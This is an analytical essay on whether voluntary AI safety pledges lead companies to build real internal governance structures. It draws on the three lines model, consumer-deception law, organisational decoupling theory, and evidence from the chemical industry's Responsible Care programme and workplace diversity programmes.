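# Do voluntary AI safety commitments help organisations build internal governance structures?

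## Pledges, governance structures and the two arguments about them

A voluntary AI safety commitment, or pledge, is a public promise about safety that no law obliges an AI company to make. The company may make it to a government, other companies or the public. A company that formally joins a pledge is called a signatory. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to eight commitments at the White House. *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (Morar and Trivedi, 2023) describes these as ranging from security testing to public reports. In May 2024, 16 developers from several countries signed another set of commitments at a summit in Seoul, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The White House accord of September 2026 is another recent pledge.

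Many of the signatories are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. At Seoul they promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are documents on how each company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

Pledges are public, but their effects inside a company are much harder to see, and people disagree about them. Supporters think a pledge leads the company to appoint someone to a new role, set up a committee and adopt procedures that last after the publicity ends. Critics think a pledge often substitutes for these changes, because the company either creates a committee with no influence or doesn't create one at all, and that it may also make legislators less likely to regulate. Both accounts are plausible, and they can be true of different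 companies at the same time.

### What internal governance consists of

A company's internal governance structure is the set of lasting roles, committees, decision rights, reporting lines, budgets and procedures by which it controls its own AI work. For example, a company has such a structure when a standing rule forbids any launch without tests for dangerous abilities and a particular person has to sign the results. If a few researchers run those tests in the week before a launch without any such lasting arrangement, their work is useful but does not amount to a structure.

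AI companies usually start by naming an executive who answers for safety risk. Without one, two teams can each assume that the other is handling a problem. The next step is a committee that reviews each model before release. One such committee may be able to stop a release, while another with the same title may only advise the people who want to ship. The board of directors, which oversees the executives, can also assign a committee of its members to oversee safety. The board can replace the chief executive, but its outside members work part-time and know mostly what the executives tell them.

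That weakness is the reason for internal audit, a team inside the company that is independent of those it examines, checks whether controls work, and reports to the board. Finally, a company needs channels for staff concerns, so that an engineer can report a problem to someone other than the manager who caused it and be protected against retaliation.

Any of these may exist only on paper. A structure on paper is a role, committee or procedure that the company has documented, without evidence that it has staff, authority or effect. A working structure has staff, resources and authority, and there is evidence that it has changed decisions. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), a study of practitioners' own accounts of their work, suggests that this is the right distinction. In the study, whether an ethical judgement led to action depended on authority, resources, professional responsibilities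 and the organisation's priorities. Some participants had reached a clear judgement but lacked the means to act on it.

### The three lines model

The three lines model is the best-known way to fit these pieces together. It divides risk work among those who run an activity, those who oversee its risks, and independent internal auditors. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, publishes the standard version.

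Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and wants to release it in six weeks. The research lead and the product manager form the first line. They build the model and are responsible for its risks, so they test how much it could help a hacker, add filters and restrict access. A risk and compliance team forms the second line. It writes the testing policy, lends expertise and challenges the builders by asking whether they tested the final version or an earlier one, and whether the testers really tried to get past the filters. Internal audit, the third line, reviews the company's last five releases, perhaps without ever touching the model. It checks whether the required tests happened before launch, who waived them if they did not, and whether the risk team's objections ever changed anything, and then reports to the board.

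In the IIA's account, auditors are more independent than the risk team, which belongs to management and can never be fully independent of it, whatever the organisation chart looks like. Auditors answer to the board, which hires and fires their chief, approves the audit plan and meets the chief without managers present. They also decline to give assurance on anything they recently ran, so an auditor who wrote the company's hacking tests last year should not judge them this year. The IIA replaced this position paper with a new statement on 8 July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*), but the revision keeps the core structure (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

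Banks and listed companies widely adopted the model after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, but AI companies were slower to do so. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) found no public sign that either the big technology firms or the smaller research labs had implemented it. The big firms' internal audit teams paid little attention to AI's risks to society, and the labs usually had no such team. Many companies employed technical safety, ethics or policy staff who could have served in the second line, but Schuett judged that they rarely saw risk management as their job. A follow-up, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), argued for the missing third line, internal audit, but conceded that it adds friction and that senior management can capture it.

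Three years after Schuett's first article, the gap had not closed. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) sort possible audits into three levels in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Model audits examine whether the tests of a model's dangerous abilities are sound, audits of the surrounding systems cover access controls, monitoring and protection against theft, and governance audits cover board oversight, safety committees and the rules for stopping a release. Frontier developers already paid outside groups to check particular models and obtained security certificates, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking governance, or even compliance with the companies' own frontier safety frameworks. By their comparison, governance audits are the cheapest of the three, delay releases the least and stay valid the longest, so cost does not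 look like a good explanation for their absence.

It is unclear how much the three lines model improves safety. Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk and found none. There is some evidence for internal audit alone, from a small survey of 37 chief auditors at German multinationals. Managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but the survey measured only perceptions. Critics of the model add that builders are usually rewarded for shipping, that risk teams may lack the expertise to challenge them, and that several layers of oversight can leave everyone assuming that another layer has caught the problem. So even if a pledge led a company to build all three lines, that would not show that its AI models had become safer.

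### How a promise could build a structure

To understand the argument for pledges, suppose a company's chief executive announces, "Before we release any new model, we will test whether it can help with cyberattacks, and we will publish the results."

Once a company publicly pledges to test its models before release, someone has to be responsible for the testing. Before the announcement, testing may have been the private interest of a few researchers. Afterwards, a minister's office or a journalist can ask who is in charge, and the company needs an answer. The person in charge then finds that "before we release" is a deadline, and that meeting it every time takes a procedure. The procedure has to set when the model stops changing so that the tests are meaningful, what result counts as bad, and who decides what to do about a bad result. A company can improvise these decisions once, but by the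 fourth release it will probably have written them down.

Publishing the results involves more people, because whoever writes the public report has to collect facts from the relevant teams and will find out fairly quickly which teams have none. Formal reporting schemes work on this principle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the G7 Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework as the first international framework for voluntary public reporting on how organisations manage the risks of advanced AI.

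A pledge also gives staff a stronger basis for objecting. An engineer who thinks the tests are too rushed can tell a manager that this breaks the company's commitment, and quote the relevant sentence, instead of only saying that it is unwise. Staff can use the pledge in an internal dispute roughly as they would use a contract in a commercial one, even if nobody outside the company hears about it. This works only if the sentence is specific enough to quote and there is someone in the company to raise the objection with.

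Companies also copy one another. Wildeford wrote *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, as Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published frameworks and Google DeepMind updated its own. The timing fits the idea that summits work as deadlines. It shows that summits produce documents, but not whether companies backed those documents with committees and budgets.

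Copying can also affect legal liability. When an American court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. Wildeford, drawing on work by Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, argues that once a safety practice becomes common in an industry, a court may treat it as part of reasonable care. A company without the practice would then be easier to sue after an accident. If that is right, a pledge could put pressure even on companies that never signed it.

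The argument implies that these mechanisms should work much better when a pledge has a date, a reporting duty and a clear object than when it only promises to "prioritise safety research". Within days of the announcement of the White House commitments, Morar and Trivedi complained that the text had no timelines for its deliverables and no arrangements for monitoring or auditing. If the supporters are right, the 2023 pledge should therefore have had a weaker effect than a dated one.

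### The legal risk of a false public claim

Breaking a voluntary promise is usually lawful, but it can amount to deceiving customers, which is illegal. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act outlaws unfair or deceptive acts and practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it.

The FTC (1983) considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The agency does not have to show that anybody was actually deceived. It presumes that express claims are material, and it treats claims about safety as material too. It generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary people do not take seriously.

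Under this test, "we care more about safety than anyone" is probably harmless puffery, but "an independent committee reviews every model before release" is an express factual claim about safety. The company could be liable for that claim if it has released a model without the committee's review.

In 2023, the law firm Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* applied this reasoning to the White House pledge. It argued that the FTC could enforce at least some of the commitments, because senior officials of each company affirmed them in public and several companies repeated them on their own websites. The FTC had already brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes, under which American firms promised to protect Europeans' data. Joining those programmes was voluntary, but firms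 that said they complied were obliged to do so. The FTC has since given a similar warning to companies that sell access to AI models. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes it as telling them to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made".

This argument has some weak points. Companies make privacy promises to the customers whose data is at stake, but when a company promises a government that it will test for bioweapons risk, it is less obvious that a person choosing a chatbot relied on that promise. Kelley Drye also concedes that terms such as "developing" and "prioritizing" leave wiggle room, though it points out that the FTC looks at the overall impression a statement makes, not just the literal text.

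The bigger doubt is about the FTC as enforcer. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to review its investigations and orders for anything that unduly burdened AI innovation. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes the resulting enforcement as narrower but not passive. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. It still pursues false claims about AI products. For instance, it acted against Workado over the claimed accuracy of a detector of AI-written text, and obtained a proposed $18 million judgment against Air AI over promises of earnings. Both cases concern sales claims, and none of the cases DiResta discusses involves a frontier developer's safety pledge.

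State attorneys general have been bolder. States have their own consumer protection laws, which Kelley Drye calls virtually identical to the FTC's. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI treated the company's statement that safety is "core to our mission" as part of its marketing. Eight more states sued the company in October, Phillips (2026) reported in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*. California's suit is the closest to internal governance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its experimental models and tested them in secure conditions, while failing to follow its own internal policies. These are allegations, and the suits rest more on broad safety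 assurances than on any one pledge, but they show states using a company's safety statements against it.

California has also gone beyond general consumer law with an AI safety statute that prohibits large developers from making misleading statements about their compliance (Fortune, 2026). The same article reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous".

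That reply points to a difficulty for the supporters' argument. Deception law penalises companies for a gap between what they claim and what they do, and a company can close that gap by setting up the committee or by softening the claim. Legal risk should most strongly encourage a company to build real structures when it has already made a precise claim that would be embarrassing to withdraw. If the promise is still in draft, the same risk may just lead the company to make it vaguer.

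### Decoupling and substitution

The critics' case draws on the sociology of organisations. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued, in *Institutionalized Organizations*, that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because the outside world expects them, whether or not they help with the work. A hospital or school that lacks the expected office looks irresponsible, so it creates one. But the new rules may get in the way of daily work, so the organisation lets that work continue as before and avoids inspecting it too closely. Sociologists call this separation of formal structure from daily practice decoupling. It can happen even when the people who set up the office sincerely believe in it.

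Lauren Edelman's 1992 paper, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, applied the idea to law. American civil rights law told employers not to discriminate but said little about what compliance looked like. Using a survey of 346 organisations, Edelman traced how employers created visible signs of compliance, such as equal opportunity offices and written rules, and so came to shape what compliance meant. The finding is awkward for supporters of pledges because those employers faced a statute that courts could enforce. A vague promise that no court can enforce should leave at least as much room for symbolic offices.

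In an AI company, decoupling might look like a safety committee that has a charter, members and minutes, but meets after marketing has announced the launch date, sees slides the product team prepared, and has never sent anything back. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers working with generative AI, distinguishes "ethics washing" from genuine action by whether principles become regular practice, and the presence of a principle or a committee proves neither. The study also notes evidence that companies adopt internal audits less often than other ethical practices because audits are harder to carry out, which is roughly what a critic would predict.

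Competition is the main reason daily practice would resist voluntary commitments. Wildeford describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them would gain if all were careful, but each gains an advantage by moving faster while the others hold back. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes the stronger claim that incentive problems routinely undermine voluntary commitments. Weak accountability may be another reason. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) uses a standard account of accountability, which requires that outsiders can observe the conduct and that a competent body can demand a justification and impose consequences. Rost rates the frontier labs' voluntary commitments as "failing" on accountability, the lowest of four grades. This is one analyst's rating, but it is hard to name the body that would impose the consequences.

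A different worry is substitution, in which a pledge takes the place of structural change inside the company, or of a law that would have required such change. A decoupled company at least has a governance office, even if it does little, whereas a company that substitutes a pledge for structural change never creates one. For example, an executive might make a strong case in January for funding an audit team because the company has nothing to show its critics. If the company then signs a pledge in March, that case weakens, and the audit team could slip to next year's budget. An outsider would struggle to detect this because the only trace would be a proposed budget line.

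Voluntary pledges can substitute for law by reducing the pressure on legislators to act. A government that has secured a pledge can tell voters that it has acted, and companies can tell the government that a statute would be premature. The 2023 White House commitments raised this concern because they were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and no one had set a date for that. Morar and Trivedi insisted that better pledges would be "no substitute" for legislation. They also raised the opposite possibility, that toothless self-regulation might anger Congress into passing a bad law.

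Wildeford argues instead that pledges bring law closer by helping governments find out which rules are workable. In Wildeford's reading of the history, airlines first adopted safety practices through their own associations, and regulators later built binding rules on them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that company governance is moving from principles and voluntary commitments towards specific requirements in development and deployment. This shift fits Wildeford's account, but accidents and public anger could have produced the same shift even if pledges had slowed it down. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing what legislators were planning before the pledge and what they dropped after it.

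When a voluntary pledge takes the place of a law, the loss can outweigh the pledge's benefits inside the companies that signed it. For example, a pledge might lead two signatories to set up real safety committees, but also persuade a legislature to shelve a bill that would have required one at all twenty companies in the industry. Researchers who studied only the signatories would report a good result because they would miss the effect on the bill.

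### Can a structure built for show gain force?

Supporters answer the charge of decoupling with research from the same branch of sociology. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's 2012 review, *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, treated symbolic adoption as something that can have real consequences later. An office created for show can gain power without anyone deciding to give it any. Suppose a company hires a head of AI safety so that it can name one in a press release. The new head has a professional reputation to protect and takes the job seriously. She hires two people, asks product teams for test results, and gets letters from academics and officials who assume she has influence. After three years the teams send her the results without being asked, and a new chief executive who wants to abolish the post finds that doing so would be reported in the newspapers.

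A strong committee can also lose its best members, its budget or its access to the chief executive while its charter stays on the website. A single assessment of a company in the month after a pledge may therefore lead critics to dismiss an office that will matter later, or supporters to praise one whose influence has already peaked.

Bromley and Powell also distinguished two problems that people often confuse. In the first, a company does not follow its own policy. In the second, which they called a decoupling of means from ends, the company follows the policy but the policy does not achieve its purpose. An AI company could run every test its framework requires, record the results and give its committee a real veto, and still release a dangerous model because the tests measured the wrong thing. Checking whether the committee meets would not reveal this second problem.

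### A yardstick, and an invented example

Four questions help distinguish a pledge's real effects from apparent ones. Does the governance structure exist on paper? Does it have people and authority? Has it changed a decision? Would it exist without the pledge?

A charter or job title is enough to show that a governance structure exists on paper. It is harder to establish how many staff it has, what its budget is, who can overrule its staff, and whether they report to the board or to the head of product. Documents often omit these details, so interviews and workplace studies matter. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 such studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* and found meaningful progress alongside persistent problems. The hardest question is whether the structure has changed a decision, which a delayed launch, an added safeguard or a refusal would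 show. A committee with no refusals on record is not necessarily weak, since product teams may drop their worst ideas rather than bring them to it. But if a company cannot name one changed decision over several years, it has not shown that the structure affects its decisions.

The last question is whether the pledges cause companies to build governance structures, and most of the available evidence does not answer it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), for example, scored 16 companies on their public disclosures and found an average of 53%. These scores measure how closely a company's visible conduct matches its promises, so a company could get full marks for things it was doing anyway.

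An invented example shows how large the error can be. Ten of twenty AI companies sign a pledge. Two years later, eight of the signatories (80 per cent) have a safety committee, compared with three of the non-signatories (30 per cent). But seven of those eight had their committee before they signed, so the pledge can explain at most one new committee.

Even that one may be too generous. Suppose that two of the three committees among the non-signatories are also old, and one is new:

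| | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 10 |
| Had a committee before the pledge | 7 | 2 |
| Set one up afterwards | 1 | 1 |
| Have one now | 8 | 3 |

The fair comparison is between signatories and non-signatories that had no committee when the pledge was introduced. One of the three such signatories set up a committee, as did one of the eight such non-signatories. At the non-signatories' rate, the three signatories would have set up about 0.4 committees without the pledge, which leaves about 0.6 that could be due to the pledge. With numbers this small, a different decision by one company would overturn the result.

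The risk in the example is selection bias. Companies that already have governance structures may be the most likely to sign, so signing can seem to cause structures that existed before it. There are good reasons to expect this with AI pledges. A company that already has a safety committee has less new work to do after signing than a company without one. The drafting can add to the effect, because companies agree most readily to what they already do. Kelley Drye noted that some of the White House commitments reflected practices that were already common among the companies that signed.

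Checking the dates can also understate a pledge's effect. Negotiations last for months, and a company that expects a pledge may set up its committee before signing, so a committee that predates the pledge may still be partly a result of it. The pledge may also have given the seven existing committees something they lacked, such as a veto or a budget, or saved one of them from a round of cuts. And if non-signatories copy the signatories, the pledge affects both groups and the difference between them shrinks. A supporter who relies on any of these explanations has to provide evidence for it, such as a charter that changed after the signing or a former employee who remembers why the committee survived.

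## Evidence from older industries

AI pledges are recent and cover few companies, so it is hard to compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. Older industries allow better comparisons. Chemical companies have made joint safety promises since the 1980s. American law requires factories to report toxic emissions and serious accidents, and larger employers to report the demographics of their workforce. Researchers have used these records to check whether results improved after companies made promises or set up internal structures.

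### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, because most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In the United States, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that began in Canada in the mid-1980s. By 2000 the industry had adopted versions of it in 45 countries, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The American version began in October 1989, when the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body of about 180 companies, made the programme a condition of membership.

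*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes six codes that members had to follow. The codes listed more than 100 management practices, covering emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. They required companies to carry out certain functions and employ certain specialists, but let them choose their own targets. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices.

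Enforcement was light. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to verify it. The association could revoke a membership, but at the time of the study it had never expelled anyone for breaking the codes, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another. It relied on what one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", holding meetings where executives of leading companies could embarrass the laggards.

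AI pledges often have the same design. Companies agree to set up roles and procedures, each company decides how safe is safe enough, and enforcement depends on reputation.

### Effects on pollution

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions data from the federal Toxics Release Inventory and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is. They then compared each facility with others of its size and type.

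The companies that joined were larger, better known and more polluting relative to their sector than those that stayed out. A company with a bad record has its own reasons to join, since it has more to learn from the others and more need of a better reputation. With AI pledges, the opposite selection effect seems likely, with companies that have better records joining.

After 1990 the members cleaned up more slowly than non-members, but because the industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, a member could still truthfully report great progress since joining. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led non-members to improve more than members, by drawing critics' attention to them.

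The finding that members did worse is less secure than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, which removes any fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, that test depends on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did, so it had little data.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join Responsible Care that should not affect pollution at the plant under study. Suppose local pressure over a plant in New Jersey leads a company to join. All the company's plants then become members, including one in Louisiana that never faced the pressure. If the programme works, the Louisiana plant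 should become cleaner than a similar plant whose owner had no such reason to join. This method fails if the pressure also leads the company to install cleaner equipment at both plants regardless of the programme.

On this comparison, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of typical cuts. But the size of the effect depends on the data and the measure. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per employee. Its main estimate was close to zero, with a plausible range from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

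Results for one programme do not show whether voluntary programmes work in general. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial academic debate in which some researchers find voluntary pollution programmes quite effective and others, "with equal conviction", find them useless or worse.

Responsible Care did seem to help its members' reputations. One company's accident can hurt its competitors, and *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, found that this harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the programme existed. Together with the pollution results, this suggests that an industry can repair its reputation without cutting pollution faster.

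### Effects on accidents

The same programme looks much better when judged by accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimates that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69.3 per cent, or 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year.

In the raw figures, however, member plants had more accidents than non-member plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show 1.59 accidents a year per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 non-member plants, counting only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. The case for the programme therefore depends on the claim that member plants were much more dangerous to begin with.

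To correct for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the fact that the law already required cuts from companies whose emissions included a large share of certain hazardous air pollutants. Joining a programme that also called for cuts cost these companies little extra, so they were more likely to join. The researchers argue that the make-up of a company's emissions does not directly affect whether its workers get hurt, since filtering chimney emissions, for example, does not prevent a tank from exploding.

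The estimate is fragile. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than researchers usually accept, and there was no clear effect on fatal accidents alone. It also implies that without the programme the member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, almost four times the rate at non-member plants. When the researchers matched member plants with non-member plants that had similar recorded characteristics, the reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the original estimate. That would still be worth having, and they value the savings at $180 million a year.

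If both sets of results are right, the programme prevents accidents but not pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation is that it directs senior managers' attention to safety. The chief executive has to sign the annual report and face other chief executives at regional meetings, and plants have to audit themselves. This attention can prevent accidents fairly cheaply, and fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs. Cutting pollution often takes new equipment, and because the law did not restrict several of the chemicals, a company might gain nothing from the expense.

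This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not observe managers' attention or check which plants carried out their audits. If it is right, an AI pledge should work best where the company already benefits from safety and mainly needs managers to pay attention to it, such as in preventing theft of its models, and worst where keeping the promise means delaying a profitable release.

### The move to outside certification

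By the end of the 1990s some industry leaders admitted that the programme had disappointed. When Lenox presented the pollution findings again in 2002, the industry replied that the findings described an old version of the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's statement that a "modernized management system" had replaced the codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. In 2005 Responsible Care made independent certification mandatory for all participants, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

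Critical research may have sped up the change. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal government report, the work with Lenox directly helped to improve the programme. King also lists features that successful programmes tend to share, including impartial compliance checks, often by third parties, and pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

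The pollution and accident studies cover the years before this reform, so they cannot establish whether certification solved the problem, but they show that a programme can run for over a decade, with a chief executive signing every report, before outside checks of those reports become mandatory.

A certifier can confirm that a company has a pollution manager and an annual plan, but a company can have both without reducing its emissions.

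### When companies follow through

Responsible Care was a promise with almost no enforcement. Factories also make promises while a regulator is monitoring them, and in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when such promises lead to better conduct. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police their own compliance with the law. They measured whether compliance practices and results then improved, which tests decoupling more directly than the Responsible Care studies do.

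Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Surveillance and threats are different kinds of pressure. Regular inspections give a factory a continuing reason to keep its promise, while a factory that promises only because an official has just threatened it may want only to end the threat, and may lose interest once it has passed.

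Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

The selection problem also applies to this evidence. Managers who volunteer without being threatened may already care more about compliance than those who have to be pushed, in which case the absence of a threat did not make them care more. The finding on surveillance is harder to explain this way. Regulators usually watch the worst offenders most closely, which should make heavily watched facilities look less reliable, yet those were the ones that followed through.

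When companies made the first White House AI commitments in 2023, no American agency inspected frontier models the way environmental regulators inspect factories. Short and Toffel's results suggest that the commitments would have been more effective with such inspections, even if the inspectors had no power to enforce the commitments themselves.

### Committees and staff compared with training

The chemical industry studies measured commitments and outcomes, but none recorded whether members had appointed the specialists or set up the procedures that the codes called for. Research on workplace diversity partly fills this gap because it measures internal structures directly.

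*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared seven kinds of diversity programme at 708 private workplaces in the United States. Employers had to report the race and sex of their managers to the government every year, which gave the researchers figures from 1971 to 2002. The researchers also interviewed a manager at each workplace, usually someone from human resources, to find out when each programme had started and ended. They could then compare each workplace before and after a change, while allowing for national trends, workplace size, lawsuits and many other factors.

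Three of the seven programmes put someone in charge: a diversity committee, full-time diversity staff, and an affirmative action plan, which federal contractors had to write. *Designing more effective practices for reducing workplace inequality* (2020), a later review, notes that such a plan may involve assigning responsibility, setting goals and timetables, and creating internal reporting and auditing systems. The other four tried to change managers' behaviour through training or evaluations, or to help individual employees through networks or mentors.

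The table gives the average change in the odds that a manager at the workplace belonged to each group while the programme was running. A dash means no statistically significant change.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
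| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programmes | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programmes | – | +24% | – |

Committees and full-time staff were the only programmes followed by gains for all three groups. Training had no clear benefit for any of them. In 2002, 39 per cent of the workplaces offered training, compared with 19 per cent that had a committee and 11 per cent that had full-time staff.

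The changes were small in absolute terms. At the average workplace that set up a committee, white women's share of management rose from 23.0 to 26.2 per cent, and black women's from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent. The records group almost all managers in a single category, so they do not show whether anyone reached executive level.

Some of the other programmes worked better when someone was in charge. Mentoring, for example, was followed by large gains for black women at workplaces that also had a committee, staff or a plan, but not at other workplaces. Kalev and colleagues attribute this to decoupling, in which managers busy with production and budgets drop a goal that everyone is responsible for but that is nobody's main job. Someone whose job is to watch the figures can keep raising the subject.

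However, appointing someone may not be enough. Federal rules said that the person in charge of an affirmative action plan must have "authority, resources, support of and access to top management". These conditions roughly separate a working structure from one that exists only on paper, but the researchers recorded only whether a programme existed, so their averages mix strong committees with weak ones.

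The method rules out the possibility that employers with committees had always been keener on diversity, but not that they became keener around the time they set one up. If a new chief executive sets up a committee and also starts promoting more women, the method cannot separate the committee's effect from the chief executive's. Interviewees may also have misremembered dates from decades earlier, although the results held when the researchers used only data from 1990 onwards.

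Outside pressure mattered in this study too. The odds rose by about 8 per cent for both white women and black men after a government compliance review, and by about 15 per cent for white women after a discrimination lawsuit. Kalev and colleagues also cite earlier research by Jonathan Leonard on 3,091 federal contractors, which found that hiring goals had positive effects even though virtually no employer reached them. By analogy, the targets in an AI company's pledge may change the company even if it misses them.

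For AI companies, this study is the best evidence from older industries that a named person or a committee can do more than a training course or a statement of values. But many of the employers it covers were acting under a legal duty, so it doesn't show whether a voluntary promise would have led them to create these structures.

### Whether voluntary action weakens support for law

Critics of Responsible Care also worried that a pledge could take the place of a law. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report that the researcher Michael Givel used previously confidential trade association documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Such documents can show what the industry hoped the programme would do, but not whether it held off regulation.

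In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz used experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often press for environmental rules, respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

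The researchers controlled what people learned about the companies, so selection is not a problem here. But the experiments measured only opinions. A legislator's vote also depends on lobbying, party leaders and disasters in the news, and a drop in support for a rule does not mean the rule would otherwise have passed.

Governments try to get every leading AI company to sign a pledge, with good reason, because a company that doesn't sign could undercut the others. But if the experiments are a guide, a pledge that every company signs is also the most likely to persuade the public that a law is unnecessary.

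### How far this carries over to AI developers

The most obvious obstacle is the small sample. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied thousands of plants and still got an uncertain answer. If each of the 16 Seoul signatories had serious accidents at the rate of a member chemical plant, the group would have about one every four years. If the pledge then cut that rate by 69 per cent, the group would have about one every 13 years, and researchers would need decades to detect the difference.

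Researchers studying the chemical industry also had a public record of emissions from before the American programme began. King and Lenox point out that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. There is no comparable record of harms from AI in the years before developers made their first pledges, and the harms that worry people most, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon, may never have happened. Researchers can more easily find out whether a company has a safety committee than whether the committee has made a catastrophe less likely.

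Membership may also protect a company in court. King and Lenox note that after an accident, a member could cite the programme as evidence that it had followed accepted practice and was not negligent. The same legal rule that could make it easier to sue an AI company that has not signed a pledge might therefore protect one that signed but did little else.

Frontier AI may have more in common with nuclear power than with chemicals, because only a few companies are involved. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to set standards and inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. A small group helps because each member has a large stake in the industry's reputation and can see what the others are doing.

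But the nuclear operators had advantages that AI companies lack. Government regulation limited competition between them, so a careful operator did not risk losing its customers to a careless one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", also backed the industry's institute. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

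## Company AI principles at Microsoft and Google since 2018

In 2018, Microsoft and Google each published AI principles on their own, unlike the chemical companies, which made their promises jointly through a trade association that could at least embarrass members that fell behind. Microsoft and Google could each rewrite their principles without asking anyone. Both went on to set up offices and review procedures. Their histories therefore show what can develop from a promise that a company makes only to the public, and how easily the company can take it back.

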